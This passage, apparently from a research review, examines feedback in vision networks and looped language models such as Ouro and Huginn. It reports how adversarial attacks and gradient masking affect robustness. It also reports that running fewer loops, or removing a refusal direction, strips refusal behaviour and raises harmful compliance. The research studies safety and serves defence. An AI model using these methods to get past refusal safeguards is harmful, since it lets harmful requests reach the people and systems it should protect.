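Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added such feedback to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two feedforward networks that had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A normal forward pass first gives every layer its activity. Each layer then predicts the activity of the one below, and the program computes the mean squared error of each prediction. Finally, every layer n updates its activity e from step t to step t+1:

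e(n, t+1) = β·f(n, t+1) + λ·d(n, t) + (1 − β − λ)·e(n, t) − α·g(n, t)

The first term contains f, the signal from the layer below, and the second contains d, the prediction from the layer above. The third term keeps part of the layer's previous activity. In the last term, g is the gradient of layer n's error in predicting the layer below. It gives the direction in which changing layer n would most increase that error, so subtracting it improves the prediction. The default values were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

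Suppose noise has lowered a unit's activity from 1.0 to 0.4, the signal from below is also 0.4, and the layer above correctly predicts 1.0. Without the last term, the new activity is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. Further steps would raise it only to about 0.47 unless the layer below also improved. If the layer above predicted the wrong object, the same update would move the unit towards the wrong value.

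Choksi and colleagues kept the original forward weights of two networks fixed and trained only the feedback weights, using clean pictures. Before its first update, each network gives the same answers as the original, so it serves as its own baseline. This isolates the effect of feedback better than comparing two separately trained networks would, although the updates still add computation and the feedback adds weights. On pictures with random noise added, both networks became more accurate over successive updates, though they lost a little accuracy on clean pictures. Their internal activity also moved closer to what the clean version of each noisy picture produced.

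Results were less clear on the wider range of damage in ImageNet-C, which contains 19 kinds of image corruption, each at five levels of severity. With the default values, feedback reduced errors for several kinds of noise, but the overall score improved only after tuning. When the researchers added feedback to ResNets, it always helped if they tuned the values separately for each type of noise, but that requires knowing the type in advance, which a network in ordinary use doesn't. They had difficulty finding one set of values that worked for all types.

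Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, start the feedback from the predicted label. Their network, CNN-F, classifies a picture and then generates the features that the picture should have if the classification is right. It blends these with the features it is currently using:

h(t+1) = h(t) + η·(g(t+1) − h(t))

Here h stands for the current features, g for the generated ones, and η for the step size. With η = 1, the generated features would completely replace the current ones, but smaller steps made training easier and the network more robust. CNN-F then classifies the blended features and can repeat the cycle. Huang and colleagues trained the whole network jointly to classify pictures and regenerate their features.

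### Larger networks since 2024

The digit networks of 2017 and 2021 had fewer than 50,000 weights. Recent studies use much larger networks and ordinary photographs, but they still rarely give the recurrent and feedforward networks equal computation. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) ran a ResNet five times on each picture, feeding part of its output back to its input and weakening the update each time. On small ImageNet pictures without noise, it classified 41.8% correctly, compared with 36.3% for a feedforward version that ran once. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.8% and 26.0%.

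The feedback network scored higher throughout, but noise lowered its score by 14 percentage points and the feedforward network's by only 10. If feedback mainly helped with hard pictures, the feedback network's lead should have grown as noise increased, at least until the pictures were too noisy to recognise. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for networks that outline the objects in a picture. As noise increased, the feedforward network fell almost to chance, while the feedback network stayed well above chance.

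*Contextual Feedback Loops* (Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) added feedback to vision transformers, which are closer to language models. It compressed the network's output into a short list of numbers and sent it back to every layer. One round of feedback raised accuracy on ImageNet from 79.4% to 80.7%, but two rounds gave 80.3% and three gave 80.0%. The version with feedback had 14% more weights than the plain one and was not compared with a plain network of equal size. As a rough comparison by computation, three rounds took 52.9 billion operations per picture, while the next larger plain transformer took 61.7 billion and reached 82.1%, with about three times as many weights.

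The strength of the feedback matters as well as the number of rounds. *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities* (2026) modelled feedback from V1 to the thalamus. The feedback reduced information loss along the pathway when it was weak enough for the network to settle, and one particular strength gave the most accurate reconstruction of the original signal.

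*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) used models to explain how people respond to a visual illusion under backward masking. A model with a feedforward and a feedback component fitted people's responses about four times better than a purely feedforward one, although both had six adjustable parameters. This is evidence for feedback in human vision, but the feedforward model had only one stage, and a deeper one might have fitted better.

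### Pictures altered to deceive a network

Unlike random noise, the small changes in an adversarial image are chosen to make a network misclassify it. Most attacks use the network's gradient to find the changes that increase its error fastest. Choksi and colleagues attacked their networks on 1,000 images that the networks otherwise classified correctly at every step. With some exceptions, the attacks succeeded less often as the number of feedback steps grew. The researchers note that their networks are still far less robust than the best defences.

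Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F and a plain network on attacked pictures, then tested CNN-F more thoroughly. They used PGD, which takes many small steps along the gradient, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying random changes instead of computing it directly. They aimed each attack either at CNN-F's first pass alone or at all its passes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. CNN-F can answer from its last pass or from the average of all passes, while the plain network has only one pass.

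| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD on first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD on all passes | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA on first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA on all passes | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |

Huang and colleagues judge each network by its lowest score. By that measure, CNN-F beats the plain network by 6 to 7 points. But under an SPSA attack on all the passes, CNN-F scored 8 to 15 points lower than the plain network.

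The PGD results are also suspicious because attacking all passes did less damage than attacking only the first. An attack on all passes takes more of the network into account, so it should do at least as much damage. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the depth of the unrolled network and to operations whose gradient the attack could only approximate. This points to gradient masking, in which damaging changes still exist but the network's gradients don't lead the attack to them. *Fortified Networks* (2018) describes a similar warning sign, in which an attack with full access to a network does worse than one without it.

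The gap between the two attacks supports this reading. The gradient attack lowered the plain network's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did. When both attacks targeted all of CNN-F's passes, the difference at its last pass was only 2 points. A better gradient attack might therefore find many more changes that lower CNN-F's accuracy.

Other defences have often failed in this way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a test has little value unless the attacker adapts the attack to the defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that many defences that looked robust depended on gradient masking and were vulnerable to attacks that got around it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradient masking even in ordinary feedforward networks that read ballot papers, caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nobody appears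 to have published an independent test of CNN-F or Predify with attacks designed around their feedback, so it is unknown how much of their reported robustness would survive such attacks.

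## Looped transformers and the first safety measurements

Looped language models raise the same difficulty as recurrent vision networks, because extra passes usually improve the answers but also add computation. Much of the evidence comes from two open-weight model families: Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, and Huginn, from Geiping and colleagues, which repeats a block of four layers. Ouro's developers measured how often it gives harmful answers at different loop counts.

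### One token, several loops

Both models follow the same basic rule:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

Here h(k) is the set of hidden states after k loops, x is the input text, and f is the repeated block, which uses the same weights in every loop. As a toy example, let h be a single number measuring how strongly the state at "process" represents the word's computing sense in "How do I kill a Python process?". Suppose the text supplies evidence x = 1 and the block averages this with the current state, so f(h, x) = 0.5h + 0.5x. Starting from 0, the state moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. It approaches 1, which is called a fixed point because another loop would not change it.

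A real block updates thousands of numbers per token and uses information from earlier tokens. In the second loop, the first repeated layer can update the question mark using the state that the token "process" had at the end of the first loop. No early layer of an ordinary transformer can do this.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a model that repeats its whole stack of layers. The smaller version has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and the larger one has 2.6 billion in 48, so four loops amount to 96 and 192 layers of computation. The last layer's output goes back into the first layer, so from the second loop on, even the earliest layers work with late-layer output. The text enters only once, as the starting state h(0), so the update rule is h(k+1) = f(h(k)). Information about the text can still persist because each layer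 adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it.

Huginn repeats only its middle block, so its two opening layers never receive input from later ones. The state starts as random numbers, and Geiping and colleagues feed the encoded text into every loop because the result would otherwise depend only on the starting state. In the toy example, removing x leaves f(h) = 0.5h, which halves the state in each loop, so its starting value fades away.

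The two teams also set loop counts differently during training. Geiping and colleagues drew them at random, with an average of 32, so that Huginn would work at many depths. Zhu and colleagues used eight loops for Ouro's first 3 trillion tokens. When training became unstable, they switched to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion.

A model can also learn not to use its loop. In one failed training run, Huginn learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32.

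### What looping buys on ordinary tasks

Ouro's scores rise steeply over the first few loops. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems. The base models have had only general training on text. The reasoning versions were trained further on worked solutions and write out their reasoning before answering.

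| Loops | 1.4B base, MMLU | 2.6B base, MMLU | 1.4B reasoning, OlympiadBench | 2.6B reasoning, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

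The gains from looping depend on the subject. Between one loop and four, Ouro's accuracy rose from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. On "moral scenarios", which ask whether a described action is clearly wrong, it rose from 24.4% to 26.3%, about what guessing among four options would give. This small gain is a reason not to assume that looping improves every kind of judgment, although the category doesn't test whether a model recognises harmful requests.

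Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the storage of facts from their use. Small looped and unlooped models trained on invented biographies stored about the same amount, roughly two bits per weight. Looping helped when a task required combining facts. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, each loop can join two known chains of facts into a longer one. The model can therefore follow a chain of D links in about 1 + log2(D) loops, so eight links take four loops. The proof assumes that every token can read every other, which Ouro's left-to-right attention doesn't allow.

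Huginn's accuracy shows a similar rise with more loops. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved none with one loop and about 35% with 32. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that passes through the middle block only once. After training on the same 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% of the problems and the single-pass model solved 1.8%.

Geiping and colleagues say Huginn's advantage is greatest on harder tasks, which would fit the comparison with the brain, but their figures only partly support this. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Huginn beat its twin by 7.2 percentage points on the easy part and by 2.2 on the hard part. The twin also did far less computation, with 8 layers to Huginn's 132, so we can't separate the effect of looping from that of depth.

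### Looping against extra layers

Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller Ouro performs about as well as Qwen3-4B, an unlooped model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. Ouro scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (82.4% against 59.6%) but lower on MMLU (67.4% against 73.2%). Four loops through Ouro's 1.4 billion weights take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through 5 billion, so Ouro saves memory but not computation. The two models were also trained on different data, which could account for part of any difference between them.

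A more controlled comparison in the same work favours separate layers. Zhu and colleagues trained looped models of several sizes, up to about 1.4 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens each. They compared each with an unlooped model that had a separate layer for every layer pass in the looped one, so it did the same amount of computation with more weights. The unlooped model had the higher average score on six benchmarks in every comparison. At the largest size, it led by 1.7 percentage points when the looped model used two loops and by 2.5 when it used four.

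The best evidence for looping at equal computation comes from artificial tasks. In one, a model had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression without writing any intermediate steps. With up to 16 operations, a network of 12 separate layers got 94.4% right and a block of three layers looped four times got 95.8%. With up to 24 operations, the scores were 34.8% and 92.2%. The unlooped network's sudden fall suggests that it may have failed to learn the harder version within the training budget, even if 12 layers could in principle solve it. Zhu and colleagues argue that repeated layers make such procedures easier to learn, because the network doesn't have to learn the same step again at each depth.

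Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, also look to training to explain the advantage of looping. On artificial sequences, they compared a single attention layer with the same layer looped three times. Both models learned the simple sequences quickly. The unlooped model then stopped improving on the complex ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 44.7% to 54.7%. They conjecture that looping changes how error varies with the weights, so that training keeps improving the model on difficult patterns. But the looped model did three times the computation, and this experiment can't show whether three separate layers would have done as well.

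The dispute is partly about whether to compare models with equal numbers of weights or equal computation. Looped models clearly do better on multi-step tasks than models with separate layers and the same number of weights. When computation is equal, models with separate layers do slightly better on general benchmarks, while looped models do better on some artificial reasoning tasks. None of these comparisons measured safety.

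### Ouro's safety test

Zhu and colleagues tested both sizes of Ouro with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful prompts in 11 prohibited categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmful rate is the share of prompts whose answers scored 5. For the base models, the researchers always took the most probable next token and stopped each answer after 128 tokens.

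The harmful rate fell as the loop count rose, for both sizes. It kept falling from five to eight loops, while the MMLU scores in the table above were already declining. Zhu and colleagues plot the rates for each loop count without listing the values. They conclude that more loops keep improving safety after they stop improving knowledge.

At four loops, the reasoning versions had harmful rates of 0.009 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 2.6-billion-parameter one, or three answers and one answer out of 330. A difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. These models could use written reasoning as well as loops, with up to 8,192 tokens of output, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of the base models.

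In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the smaller Ouro 100 harmful and 100 benign questions, all beginning with "How to", and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each question. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. With more loops, the harmful and benign questions were farther apart on the plot, and fewer of the harmful ones received unsafe answers. Most of the unsafe answers were to questions that fell between the two groups. The researchers suggest that the model gives unsafe answers partly because it doesn't distinguish these questions well from benign ones, and that more loops help it do so.

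This is plausible, but the plot can't confirm it. The state at the end of a prompt may reflect the model's upcoming refusal as well as its recognition of harm, as the work on separate harmfulness and refusal directions found. The two groups could also move apart because the model represents all kinds of differences between questions more clearly after more loops.

The evidence from Huginn is only anecdotal. Geiping and colleagues gave the model one unsafe question and measured how far each token's state was from its state after 128 loops. The states settled most slowly at the key part of the question, which could mean the model needs longer to process what makes a request unsafe. But they didn't test a matched harmless question, and Huginn's states also settled slowly at important words in other prompts.

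### How far the safety result reaches

The most important gap is the lack of a matched unlooped control. Ouro with one loop is technically an ordinary 24-layer or 48-layer transformer, but it learned in training to rely on later loops. With one loop, the smaller reasoning version solves only 2.2% of the olympiad problems. Some of the safety gain from one loop to four may therefore come from turning a model that barely works into one that does. A model evidently doesn't need loops to reach the smaller Ouro's harmful rate of 0.009, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an unlooped reasoning model, had the same rate.

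HEx-PHI also contains only plainly stated harmful prompts, so a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything or even by answering every prompt with nonsense. Zhu and colleagues don't report refusal rates on benign prompts by loop count, so readers can't calculate a refusal gap from their results. This matters most beyond four loops because, if the model becomes less capable there, its harmful answers may be too incomplete to earn the highest harmfulness score, even though it still tries to help.

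The automatic judge adds some uncertainty, since an answer that moves from 5 to 4 counts as an improvement even though it may still be quite harmful. The 128-token limit could also cut off harm that would appear later in an answer. The results for the two model sizes are not fully independent, because both models belong to one family and share much of their training. The larger model was made by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers partway through training.

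Ouro was trained with eight loops for its first 3 trillion tokens, so Zhu and colleagues are only partly right to describe its results at five to eight loops as extrapolation beyond the trained count. Later training may have overwritten what the model learned during that stage.

### Why more loops can hurt

On other tasks, Ouro and Huginn do get worse with too many loops. One reason is that a loop can move the hidden state in a useful direction but too far. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Direction, Wrong Step* by taking only part of a loop's step. If a loop would move the state from h to h + D, they used h + αD, with α between 0 and 1, and measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

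For example, suppose the model's support for the correct answer changes by 0.4α − 0.6α², where α is the fraction of the step taken. A quarter of the step raises support by 0.0625, but the full step lowers it by 0.2.

Guo and colleagues found that 364 of 500 competition mathematics problems lost support in the smaller Ouro's fifth loop. In 179 of these (49%), the step started in a helpful direction but went too far. The share was 40% on GSM8K. For Huginn's twentieth loop, it was 22% on the competition problems and 15% on GSM8K. In four sets of tests across the two model families, taking a quarter of the step turned 72% to 83% of these overshooting loops into gains.

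Overshooting was much rarer on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. It explained only 4.5% of the smaller Ouro's losses and 1.4% of Huginn's. In nearly all the other cases, the loop gave no initial benefit, so a shorter step of the same kind would not reliably have helped. The method also measures only the model's immediate support for the correct answer. Because it needs to be given that answer, it can explain some failures but can't yet prevent them in use.

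Extra loops can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) tracked Huginn's answers to 128 questions from MMLU and 128 from the hard part of ARC. Each row of the table compares the answer after an early loop with the answer after loop 32.

| Early loop | MMLU, corrected | MMLU, spoiled | ARC, corrected | ARC, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
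| 4 | 24 | 7 | 23 | 27 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

On MMLU, the loops after the fourth corrected many more answers than they made wrong. Another 30 answers changed from one wrong option to another. The loops after the sixteenth brought no measurable benefit. The ARC figures are harder to interpret. Huginn ended with only 27 of 128 answers right in this format, fewer than guessing among four options would give on average, so many of the changes in its ARC answers may be close to random.

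Ouro's safety test does not include counts of this kind. The harmful rate at each loop count is a net figure. If four loops prevented 40 harmful answers and caused 10 new ones, the plot would show only a fall of 30. An operator would want to know about the 10, especially if they had something in common.

Ouro's answers change a lot between loops. Zhu and colleagues asked the smaller Ouro model whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing, which is often ambiguous. Its answers after two loops and after four agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. Two random sets of yes-or-no answers would agree on about half, so the earlier answers were not simply rough versions of the later ones. From the fifth loop on, each loop almost always gave the same answer as the one before.

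### Decline beyond the trained count

When the number of loops rose from four to eight, Ouro's larger base model lost about 2 percentage points on MMLU, but the larger reasoning version lost 37 on OlympiadBench. An olympiad solution can run to thousands of tokens, so small errors at each token have more chance to build up than in MMLU's single-choice answers. If that is the reason, extra loops might degrade a short refusal less than long reasoning about whether to refuse.

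*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline in the smaller Ouro. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 64.5% with two loops, 67.4% with four and 55.1% with eight. Ordinary further training on mathematics raised the score with four loops to 70.5% but lowered the score with eight to 53.0%.

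They trace the problem to how small differences in the hidden state grow or shrink with each loop. If every loop halves a difference, four more loops shrink it to a sixteenth, and the state settles at a fixed point. If every loop multiplies it by 1.5, four more loops make it about five times larger, and the state drifts away from anything that occurred in training. The spectral radius describes this long-run growth or shrinkage near a fixed point, and when it is below 1, small differences die out.

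Their training method, STARS, penalises a high estimate of this number and varies the loop count at random. With it, the smaller Ouro averaged 74.2% at four loops and 65.6% at eight, a drop of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 17.5 after ordinary training on mathematics. Huginn, which also trained with random loop counts, can benefit from running well past its training average of 32 loops. After Geiping and colleagues averaged the weights from its last checkpoints, it reached its best reported GSM8K score, 47.2%, with 64 loops.

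A looped model can reach a stable state and still give the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers. When the models rescaled only the input to each layer's operations, their hidden states kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When they also rescaled the running total of the layers' outputs, the states settled, but often where the model gave wrong sums. A looped model could similarly settle on a wrong verdict about a request, and running it for longer would then not correct the mistake.

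## Whether later loops add recognition of harm or refusal

Ouro gives fewer harmful answers when it runs more loops. The extra loops may help it recognise harm, or they may help it refuse requests that it already represents as harmful. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured both recognition and refusal at each loop count in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They conclude that Ouro recognises harm after one loop and that later loops add refusal. Their results are good evidence that later loops strengthen refusal, but much weaker evidence that later loops don't improve recognition, because most of the test prompts were probably easy to classify.

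### Measuring refusal when the text breaks down

In their main tests, Azizi and colleagues gave 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to each of three Ouro models, the smaller base model and both reasoning models. The harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench and AdvBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests, and from the unsafe part of XSTest. Half of the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and half were safe prompts from XSTest. Using both kinds of prompt let the researchers calculate a refusal gap for each loop count, which Ouro's developers had not reported.

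A guard model labelled each answer as harmful or not, and as a refusal or not. At low loop counts, Ouro often writes repetitive, on-topic but useless text, which a guard model can mislabel as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. At full depth, at least 92% of answers passed this filter. With one loop, 96% of the larger reasoning model's answers to harmful prompts passed, but only 38% of the smaller one's did, so the one-loop figures for the smaller model are less reliable.

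Answer length also changes with the loop count, so the researchers measured the effect in four ways. In the basic test, the model wrote up to 512 tokens. Another version capped the written reasoning and then made the model answer, so that it couldn't run out of tokens before answering. A third took all of a model's answers to the same prompt and cut them to the length of the shortest. The fourth involved no writing and compared the probability of a sentence that begins a helpful answer ("Sure, here is how to ...") with the probability of a fixed refusal.

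With two or more loops, the three tests with written answers gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other for the same model and loop count. The test without written answers showed the same effect in both smaller models. For example, the smaller reasoning model gave the helpful sentence a higher probability on 77% of harmful prompts with one loop and on 40.5% with four, while the share for harmless prompts barely changed. This test showed no effect in the larger reasoning model.

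### Fewer loops, more harmful help

The table gives the results of the basic test and the AUROC of a probe on the model's hidden state (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last column is the share of 120 GSM8K math problems that the model solved.

| Model | Loops | Probe AUROC | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base | 1 | 0.960 | 0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
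| | 2 | 0.981 | 0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 3 | 0.983 | 0.726 | 11.7% | 71.7% |
| | 4 | 0.982 | 0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| 1.4B reasoning | 1 | 0.967 | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 3 | 0.988 | 0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| | 4 | 0.986 | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| 2.6B reasoning | 1 | 0.982 | 0.463 | 34.4% | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 0.988 | 0.801 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 3 | 0.988 | 0.815 | 3.8% | 78.3% |
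| | 4 | 0.989 | 0.834 | 3.5% | 80.0% |

The contrast is clearest in the smaller reasoning model. With two loops instead of four, it kept 89% of its mathematics accuracy, but its harmful compliance rose from 3.8% (10 of 260 answers) to 20.5% (53 of 258). Even with a single loop, the probe scored 0.967 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, compared with 0.986 at full depth.

Azizi and colleagues compare a 5.3-fold rise in harmful compliance with the 89% of its mathematics accuracy that the model kept. This makes the difference look larger than it is, because the first figure measures the growth in failures and the second measures the successes that remained. Safety still suffered more when both are measured as failures. Harmful answers became 5.3 times as common, an increase of 17 percentage points, while wrong mathematics answers became 1.4 times as common, an increase of 8 points.

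Halving the loop count hardly affected the larger reasoning model, which gave 14 harmful answers instead of 9. It complied with harmful requests much more often only when cut to one loop, where its mathematics accuracy also fell from 80% to 51.7%. An operator who tested only mathematics would notice a problem with the larger model at one loop, but might well accept the smaller model at two loops.

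Azizi and colleagues also argue that refusal declines faster than general ability. With one loop, all three models kept a smaller share of their refusal gap than of their mathematics accuracy, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for the smaller reasoning model. The evidence that refusal declines faster than the probe's score is much stronger.

The size of the effect depends on which guard model labels the answers. When a larger guard model from the same family relabelled them, the larger reasoning model's harmful compliance with one loop was 20.4% instead of 34.4%. Harmful compliance still fell with more loops in all three models. It also fell in Huginn after Azizi and colleagues had given it safety training at full depth, from 19.4% with four loops to 4.0% with eight and 3.1% with 32. But they don't report probe scores for Huginn, so the evidence for separating recognition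 from refusal in looped models comes from Ouro alone.

### Harm is readable after one loop

For each loop count, Azizi and colleagues trained a separate probe on the last token's hidden state, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. They repeatedly trained each probe on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. One loop of Ouro already passes through 24 or 48 layers, which makes the high score after one loop less surprising.

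Ordinary models show a similar pattern within a single pass. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from normal ones using the hidden states of several model families. The classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy within the first few layers, even in base models with no safety training. In the middle layers, safety-trained models began to favour negative words for harmful prompts and positive words for normal ones, and later layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. The base models didn't link harmful and normal prompts to negative and positive words in this way. Ouro's later loops may do some of what later layers do in an ordinary model.

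The best evidence that later loops add refusal rather than recognition of harm comes from the change between two loops and four. In the smaller reasoning model, the probe's score stayed level (0.987 and 0.986), while harmful compliance fell from 20.5% to 3.8%. Between one loop and two, the probe's score and the refusal gap both rose, so better recognition could account for some of that improvement.

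*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that a probe at the end of a prompt might detect the upcoming refusal instead of the harm. But with one loop, the smaller reasoning model refused only 31% of the harmful prompts in the basic test, and the probe still separated nearly all of them from the harmless ones. The probe must therefore also have used something other than the upcoming refusal, though not necessarily a representation of harm.

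### How the refusal direction changes

Azizi and colleagues looked for what the early state lacks by computing a refusal direction:

u = average hidden state of refused prompts − average hidden state of answered prompts

This method comes from research on ordinary models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing such a direction largely stopped models from refusing, and that adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

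For Ouro, Azizi and colleagues computed a direction after each loop and measured its cosine similarity to the direction at full depth, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. After one loop, the similarity was 0.412 for the smaller base model, 0.486 for the smaller reasoning model and 0.842 for the larger reasoning model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a hidden state has only two numbers. At full depth, refused prompts average (3, 1) and answered ones (1, 1), so the refusal direction is (2, 0). After one loop, the averages are (1.8, 2.8) and (1, 1), so the direction is (0.8, 1.8). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.8 / √(0.8² + 1.8²), or about 0.41. A new probe can use both numbers to separate the groups easily. But if the model's output depends only on the first number, the difference that affects it is 0.8 after one loop, less than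 half the difference of 2 at full depth.

The full-depth direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at 0.887 when Azizi and colleagues used it to score the smaller reasoning model's one-loop states. A new probe trained on those states reached 0.967. They conclude that the information is present after one loop, but that the direction that turns it into a refusal hasn't settled.

The similarity may also be low because the groups contain different prompts after one loop than at full depth, which would happen if prompts were sorted into refused and answered by the model's behaviour at each loop count. The two averages would then point in different directions even if the model represented each prompt in much the same way. At full depth, the refused group is also nearly the same as the harmful group, so the direction mixes harm with refusal, although *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal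 Separately* found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

Azizi and colleagues argue that models whose direction settles earlier keep more of their safety behaviour. The larger reasoning model fits this pattern, but the two smaller models don't. Of those two, the base model had the lower similarity after one loop but kept more of its refusal gap (36%, compared with 16% for the smaller reasoning model). Three models are also too few to establish the relationship.

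Causal tests also gave mixed results. Removing the refusal direction at full depth stopped the smaller base model from refusing most harmful prompts. The effect was much weaker in the smaller reasoning model and slight in the larger one, so refusal in those models probably depends on other directions as well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals in other models. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or missing information.

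Azizi and colleagues also added the full-depth direction to the hidden state after one loop. In the smaller reasoning model, this raised the refusal gap from −0.17 to 0.22, but the model then refused 69% of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same length raised the gap to −0.05, so about a third of the improvement may have come from changing the state in any direction. In the other two models, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose by similar amounts, so the gap grew by only 0.05 and 0.02.

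This failure counts against the idea that the one-loop model lacks only the final step to refusal. Because the added direction pushes every prompt equally towards refusal, it can restore selective refusal of harmful prompts only if those prompts are already closer to being refused. The push had almost no such effect in two of the three models, which suggests that their information about harm was not yet in a form that refusal could use. A different strength of push might have worked better, but a fixed push seems unlikely to replace the later loops.

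### Ordinary models with fewer layers

Reducing computation harms any model, so Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from two ordinary models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which have 28 layers each. With a quarter of its layers removed, Qwen3 solved fewer than 1% of the mathematics problems, so only the smallest cuts allow a useful comparison.

With two layers removed, Qwen3 kept 62.5% of its mathematics accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5 kept about 51% of its accuracy and 81% of its gap. In both models, the 95% interval for the difference between the two percentages excluded zero. Mathematics therefore declined before refusal, the opposite of the order in Ouro. Azizi and colleagues found no setting in which either ordinary model had stopped refusing but clearly still followed instructions.

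The control makes it less likely that every loss of computation harms refusal first, but it doesn't show that looping itself is responsible. Ouro learned during pretraining to predict text after each loop, so it can still write fairly well when it stops early. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to work with layers missing. With two layers removed, only 35% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts passed the filter for broken text, compared with 99% for the smaller reasoning version of Ouro at half its loops.

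An ordinary model trained to stop early or skip layers would be a fairer control. The layer-skipping versions of Llama that Li and Harris studied are closer to this, and they gave harmful answers to some prompts that a probe had flagged as dangerous. Any model whose training lets it write fluently with less computation may therefore stop refusing harmful prompts before it stops recognizing them, whether it skips layers or runs fewer loops.

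### Safety verdicts in words

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) tested recognition of harm separately from refusal by asking Ouro to judge whether an answer was safe. They tested all four Ouro models with one to eight loops on BeaverTails, a collection of question-answer pairs with safety labels. For comparison, they trained probes on the models' hidden states for 16,000 pairs, then tested both the probes and the models' verdicts on another 2,000.

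With more loops, the verdicts generally became more accurate and the probes slowly became less accurate. Both changes narrowed the gap between them. Chen and colleagues plot these trends without listing the values, so the size of the changes is unclear. They found the same pattern when Ouro judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, which suggests that it isn't specific to harm.

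Stronger refusal can't explain the better verdicts, because the task was to classify an answer, not to decide whether to help. The later loops apparently made the model better at using information that a probe could already detect, and in that sense they improved recognition. Some of the gain may instead come from better instruction-following, since Ouro with one loop does poorly at many tasks.

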